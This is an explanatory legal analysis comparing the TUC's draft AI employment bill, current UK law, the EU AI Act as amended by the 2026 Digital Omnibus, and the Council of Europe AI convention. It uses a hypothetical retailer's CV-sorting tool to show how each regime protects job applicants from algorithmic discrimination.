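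She should ask for the explanation first, because the retailer would no longer owe her one once it had personally reconsidered the decision. She would also have had no say when the retailer introduced the software, because the duties to consult cover existing staff and their representatives but not jobseekers.

A larger weakness is the exception that lets an employer withhold an explanation of a decision if providing one is "not reasonably practicable". The notes apply this to a man who was never shown an advertisement for a nursing job. The system had analysed over a million people, and the employer could not reasonably work out why it left him out. The right to an explanation is therefore weakest where the software is most opaque. The section on human review contains the same exception, still worded as a difficulty in providing an explanation. That looks like a drafting mistake, since a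 person can reread a CV without knowing how the software scored it, but as written it could let an employer with an opaque system refuse both an explanation and a human review.

The bill would help the applicant more if she claimed discrimination. Under section 29, once she alleged that the retailer had discriminated through its reliance on AI, the retailer would have to prove that it had not. She would not first have to prove facts that suggested discrimination. Allen and Masters reasoned that claimants should not lose because a system is a black box.

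In return, an employer that could not prove this would have a new defence if it met three conditions:

1. It did not create or modify the system.
2. It audited the system for discrimination, at every stage of its development, before using it for high-risk decisions.
3. It had safeguards in place after the audit, including monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

The tribunal would consider whether the employer had followed EHRC guidance and technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified the system. An employer that used the system for a purpose it had not originally envisaged would lose the defence.

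This is a surprising provision in a trade union's bill, because it gives employers a defence that the Equality Act currently does not. In one of the notes' examples, a company buys software to put together project teams, audits it and reviews its effects each year. A woman complains that the software keeps giving her inferior projects because of her sex. The company cannot explain why she gets them, but its defence succeeds. She might be able to pursue someone else in the supply chain, but that would probably be harder than suing her employer. The drafters evidently accepted that some claimants would lose so that many more employers would check their software, which may be a reasonable compromise if the audits work.

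Allen and Masters had written in their article for the Discrimination Law Association that they were "somewhat sceptical" that a new international standard for managing AI could detect and eliminate bias. Under the bill, tribunals would take account of compliance with technical standards, so the bill's value to claimants would depend heavily on the EHRC demanding better ones.

The requirement to audit every stage causes the opposite problem, because those stages include gathering the training data and choosing the model. A retailer that buys finished software is unlikely to be able to inspect either without the supplier's cooperation. The defence would be almost unusable if a tribunal applied the requirement strictly, but applying it leniently would reward businesses for producing paperwork.

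### Objections to the bill and its fate

Cost is the most obvious objection. The retailer rejected 2,970 of its 3,000 applicants, and if one in ten of them asked for a human review, it would have to complete nearly 300, each within 28 days. Ministers had already worried about human review at this scale when they considered removing Article 22. The bill limits the burden by excluding vexatious and excessive requests and letting ministers relax many duties for employers with fewer than ten staff, and it would normally take effect only after two years. A large retailer that saves thousands of hours of sifting could probably afford 300 reviews. A company with 15 employees would find the annual assessments and consultations harder to justify.

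The government's general objection that legislation goes out of date quickly has less force against the draft bill, which would require ministers to review the main definitions at least every two years and let them amend those definitions by order with Parliament's approval. But a minister hostile to the law could use the same power to narrow what counts as high-risk. Critics of the data protection reforms had objected to ministers holding powers of that kind.

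The bill has not become law. The published draft leaves blank the name of whoever would present it to Parliament and the limits on compensation.

### UK policy in late 2026

The UK still has no general AI statute, and the white paper's principles have no statutory force. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure this. Some in Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

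Ministers have nevertheless sought some legal powers over AI companies. That same month they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then argued against a British AI law in a BBC interview. He warned that it could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. That is a serious argument about rules for the companies that build those models, which might launch elsewhere. It has little bearing on most of the TUC bill, which places its duties on British employers. The audit defence is the exception, because it would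 need suppliers to reveal how they built their systems. Employers already have to comply with the Equality Act when they use American recruitment software, and American companies still sell it to them.

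## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention as comparisons

The EU has passed the kind of general AI law that British ministers decided against. Allen and Masters described it under the heading "European Union leads the way" in their March 2024 article for the Discrimination Law Association, three months before the EU adopted it. They considered the EU ahead because it was legislating while the UK relied on principles without legal force. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* similarly contrasts the EU with the many regulators that had only issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Allen and Masters also expected the EU's new AI Office to produce guidance that would help British lawyers assess systems used in the UK.

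### Four levels of risk

The Act regulates an AI system mainly according to its use:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans a short list of practices. They include inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and using biometric data to deduce someone's race or trade union membership.
- **High risk:** suppliers and users must meet strict duties. This level covers safety components in products such as lifts, and a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring.
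- **Limited risk:** people must disclose what they are doing, for example when they publish an artistic deepfake.
- **Minimal risk:** systems such as spam filters have almost no special duties.

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules.

The bans could affect the video interview software that Allen and Masters discussed in 2021, which scored facial movement and tone of voice. A supplier that used those signals to infer an applicant's emotions would risk breaking EU law. The UK has no equivalent ban, although the TUC draft bill included one.

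### A CV-sorting tool in Dublin

Suppose the retailer that recruits in both London and Dublin buys software that scores CVs and gives its recruiters a ranked list. Recruitment is a listed use, so the tool is high-risk unless it is covered by an exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, exempts a tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database. It treats a tool that names the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. Another high-risk example is a background check that flags unexplained employment gaps, which could easily include maternity leave.

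The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in its *Employment Spotlight* that human involvement does not by itself change the classification. It bases this on non-binding draft guidelines, which the Commission published in May 2026, according to Drake (2026). By contrast, the UK's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved.

The supplier has most of the work to do. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the main duties. Before selling the tool, the supplier must:

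1. identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against measures chosen in advance;
2. use sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them;
3. document how the tool meets the Act's requirements and make it record events automatically;
4. give the retailer instructions that state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

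The second duty should lead the supplier to notice that past recruiters marked down career gaps, and that this mostly affected women. It would then have to deal with the problem before the software rejected anyone. However, the supplier of a recruitment tool assesses its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

The retailer's duties are lighter. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the tool's instructions for use, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Before using a high-risk system on existing staff, it would have to inform them and their representatives, but would not have to seek their agreement.

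A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the explanation as a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

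### The same tool in London

British law covers some of this already, though often only after something has gone wrong.

| | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | UK law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking for bias before sale** | The supplier must examine its data and address biases. | The supplier has no equivalent duty. A public body buying the tool must consider its effects on equality. |
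| **Assessing risk** | The supplier must manage risks throughout the tool's life. | The employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its use of personal data is likely to be high-risk. |
| **Human oversight** | The employer must assign trained people with authority. | An applicant can ask for human intervention if the decision was solely automated. |
| **Explaining a rejection** | The applicant can ask about the tool's role, even if a recruiter made the final decision. | She can ask for her data, but has a right to an explanation of the decision only if it was solely automated. |
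| **Compensation for discrimination** | The Act provides none, so she must rely on national equality law. | She can claim under the Equality Act. |

The largest gap in UK law concerns the supplier. The London applicant can sue the retailer, but nobody has to run the tests that might prove her case. The EHRC can demand documents in a formal investigation, but it cannot obtain the results of a bias test that the supplier never carried out. In Ireland, the public bodies that enforce equality law will be able to obtain a supplier's records through the authority that supervises AI products.

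The comparison therefore supports Allen and Masters more on transparency than on the definition of discrimination. The AI Act would make an unlawful penalty for a career gap easier to detect.

Some British businesses will have to comply with the EU AI Act anyway. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*, a UK company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates in the EU may fall directly under the Act. A supplier that sells the same software in both markets may find it cheaper to test it once, to the Act's standards. That would help applicants in London but would not give them any new rights.

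### The 36-month date and the 2026 delay

Allen and Masters wrote that the high-risk duties would apply after 36 months, which was wrong for the systems that mattered most to their readers. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) set the 36-month date for AI in regulated products, but required recruitment tools and the other listed uses to comply after 24 months, by 2 August 2026.

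The EU then changed the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on recruitment tools would have begun. The timetable is now:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans began to apply.
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.
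- 2 December 2026: a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent began to apply.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties begin for recruitment and the other listed uses.
- 2 August 2028: they begin for AI in regulated products.

Recruitment tools thus have 40 months from the Act's entry into force, longer than even the mistaken figure in the article.

The exemption for existing products may matter more than the 16-month delay. The high-risk duties do not apply to a tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027 until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so if the supplier sells one copy in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies afterwards. The retailer could buy one in 2029 and owe none of the duties above. Frequent software updates may limit the exemption in practice, depending largely on what counts as a significant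 change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify recruitment tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an applicant rejected today probably cannot use it.

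For now, neither the London applicant nor the Dublin one benefits from the high-risk duties. The Dublin applicant's clearest advantage comes from an older law, the GDPR, because the EU still has Article 22 while the UK has relaxed its version. The EU was ahead in passing AI legislation, but that legislation has so far given job applicants little new protection beyond the bans.

The Omnibus did make one change close to what Allen and Masters had asked for in 2021. It widened the circumstances in which businesses may use special category data to detect and correct bias. Employers who meet strict conditions on security and deletion can now do so if other data would not work. But the provision expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, and Allen and Masters had wanted such a duty.

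### Cost and rigidity

The delay gives some support to British ministers' view that AI legislation can be rigid and expensive. The EU itself acknowledged "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" and had to amend the Act before the main duties on recruitment tools applied. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, so for about eight months businesses had to prepare for a deadline that might move. Companies that delayed their preparations did better than those that had paid to be ready on time.

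Competitiveness was also a motive. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented the Omnibus as part of a wider effort to cut administrative burdens, following EU leaders' 2024 call for a "simplification revolution". The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the new law lets small and medium-sized suppliers provide simpler documentation. The law also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures that support staff learning.

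These changes are stronger evidence against the EU's timetable than against its duties. The EU attributed the problems mainly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It kept recruitment on the high-risk list and still requires suppliers to examine their data for bias. A British law could avoid these problems by setting its start dates only once the standards were ready, but whoever writes the standards would then have some control over when people get their rights.

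### Technical standards and the code of practice

Standards matter because the Act states its duties broadly. For example, it requires "sufficiently representative" data but does not specify how many CVs from disabled applicants a supplier must include. European standards bodies are writing more detailed specifications. If the EU formally recognises one, a supplier that follows it is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly intended to allow standards to be ready first.

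Allen and Masters spoke in 2022 at a conference on certification held by the European standards bodies. They expected British and European standards to converge as trade in AI systems grew. They also thought that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the following year that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, might fail to detect and eliminate bias. They did not explain why, but one fairly obvious reason is that a management standard checks whether a company has policies, assigns responsibility and reviews its risks. A supplier could do all of this and still sell a tool that marks down applicants with career gaps, because nobody had thought to compare their scores with those of other applicants.

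Certification still has some value, because a company that has to record its risks is more likely to test for bias. An employer should ask for the test results as well as the certificate. An ISO certificate does not by itself create the presumption under EU law.

Allen and Masters also had a small part in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Cloisters' *Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters contribute to the drafting* (2024) reported that Allen, working with Masters, attended the drafting group's first meeting on 30 September 2024, and that they were one of 13 groups selected from the UK. Cloisters did not describe any proposals they made, so their influence is hard to judge. The code is for companies that build general-purpose models and covers matters such as transparency, copyright and serious risks, so it has little to do with a retailer's CV-sorting tool. Unlike following a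 recognised standard, following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is much more general than the EU Act. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, although it binds only states that ratify it. The treaty has seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The December 2023 draft that Allen and Masters summarised also included the preservation of health and the environment, which negotiators later dropped as a separate principle. The final text requires effective ways to complain and, where appropriate, notice that a person is dealing with an AI system.

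At a 2025 session reported in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, said that the treaty was not perfect and that negotiators had settled on abstract principles partly because they had only about a year and a half to negotiate. Murielle Popa-Fabre, an adviser on AI policy, said at the same session that China's rules for generative AI are more specific. They require acceptable answers to 90% of 1,000 test questions. The treaty has no such thresholds and leaves each country to decide how to put the principles into practice.

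This freedom is greatest when states regulate private companies. A state that ratifies must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but it can choose different measures for other companies as long as they address the risks. The UK could therefore ratify and argue that the Equality Act and the UK GDPR already deal with the retailer's software.

The UK signed the convention in September 2024, as did the United States and the EU, but had not ratified it by February 2026. Having signed, the UK must not defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's duties. Even if the UK ratified, the London applicant could not sue under the treaty, because a treaty creates rights in British courts only if Parliament legislates.

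### What the Strasbourg court could do with it

Allen and Masters overstated the role of the Council of Europe's AI standards when they wrote that these "will form the basis for any assessment" of AI issues by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Court enforces a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and its protocols. It could not find the UK in breach of the Framework Convention, even after ratification. The states that join the Framework Convention oversee it themselves, through regular meetings and reports.

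The Court can still use other treaties to interpret the rights it does enforce. In *Demir and Baykara v Turkey*, a 2008 case about collective bargaining, it relied on international labour standards to decide what freedom of association included. It also held that a treaty could be relevant even if the state concerned had not ratified it. The Framework Convention could therefore help the Court decide, for example, how much a government must disclose about an algorithm that refuses someone benefits. Allen and Masters wrote "will form the basis", but "may inform" would have been accurate. The Court can also decide such cases without an AI treaty. In *Glukhin v Russia* in 2023, it ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's right to private life by using facial recognition to find and arrest him.

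This indirect route matters more to the UK since Brexit. New judgments of the EU's court no longer bind British judges, so a future equivalent of *Danfoss*, the ruling on opaque pay systems, would only be persuasive in the UK. But the UK is still in the Council of Europe. The published article says Brexit "has had an impact" on that membership, presumably a slip for "no impact". Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account and, as far as possible, interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights. A Strasbourg ruling on secret algorithms could change how a British judge reads existing equality or data protection law.

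The route works best for challenges to government systems, such as the Home Office's asylum tools, because the European Convention binds states. The applicant rejected by a private retailer would have to argue that British law had failed to protect her rights. She would also normally have to go through the British courts before taking her case to Strasbourg.
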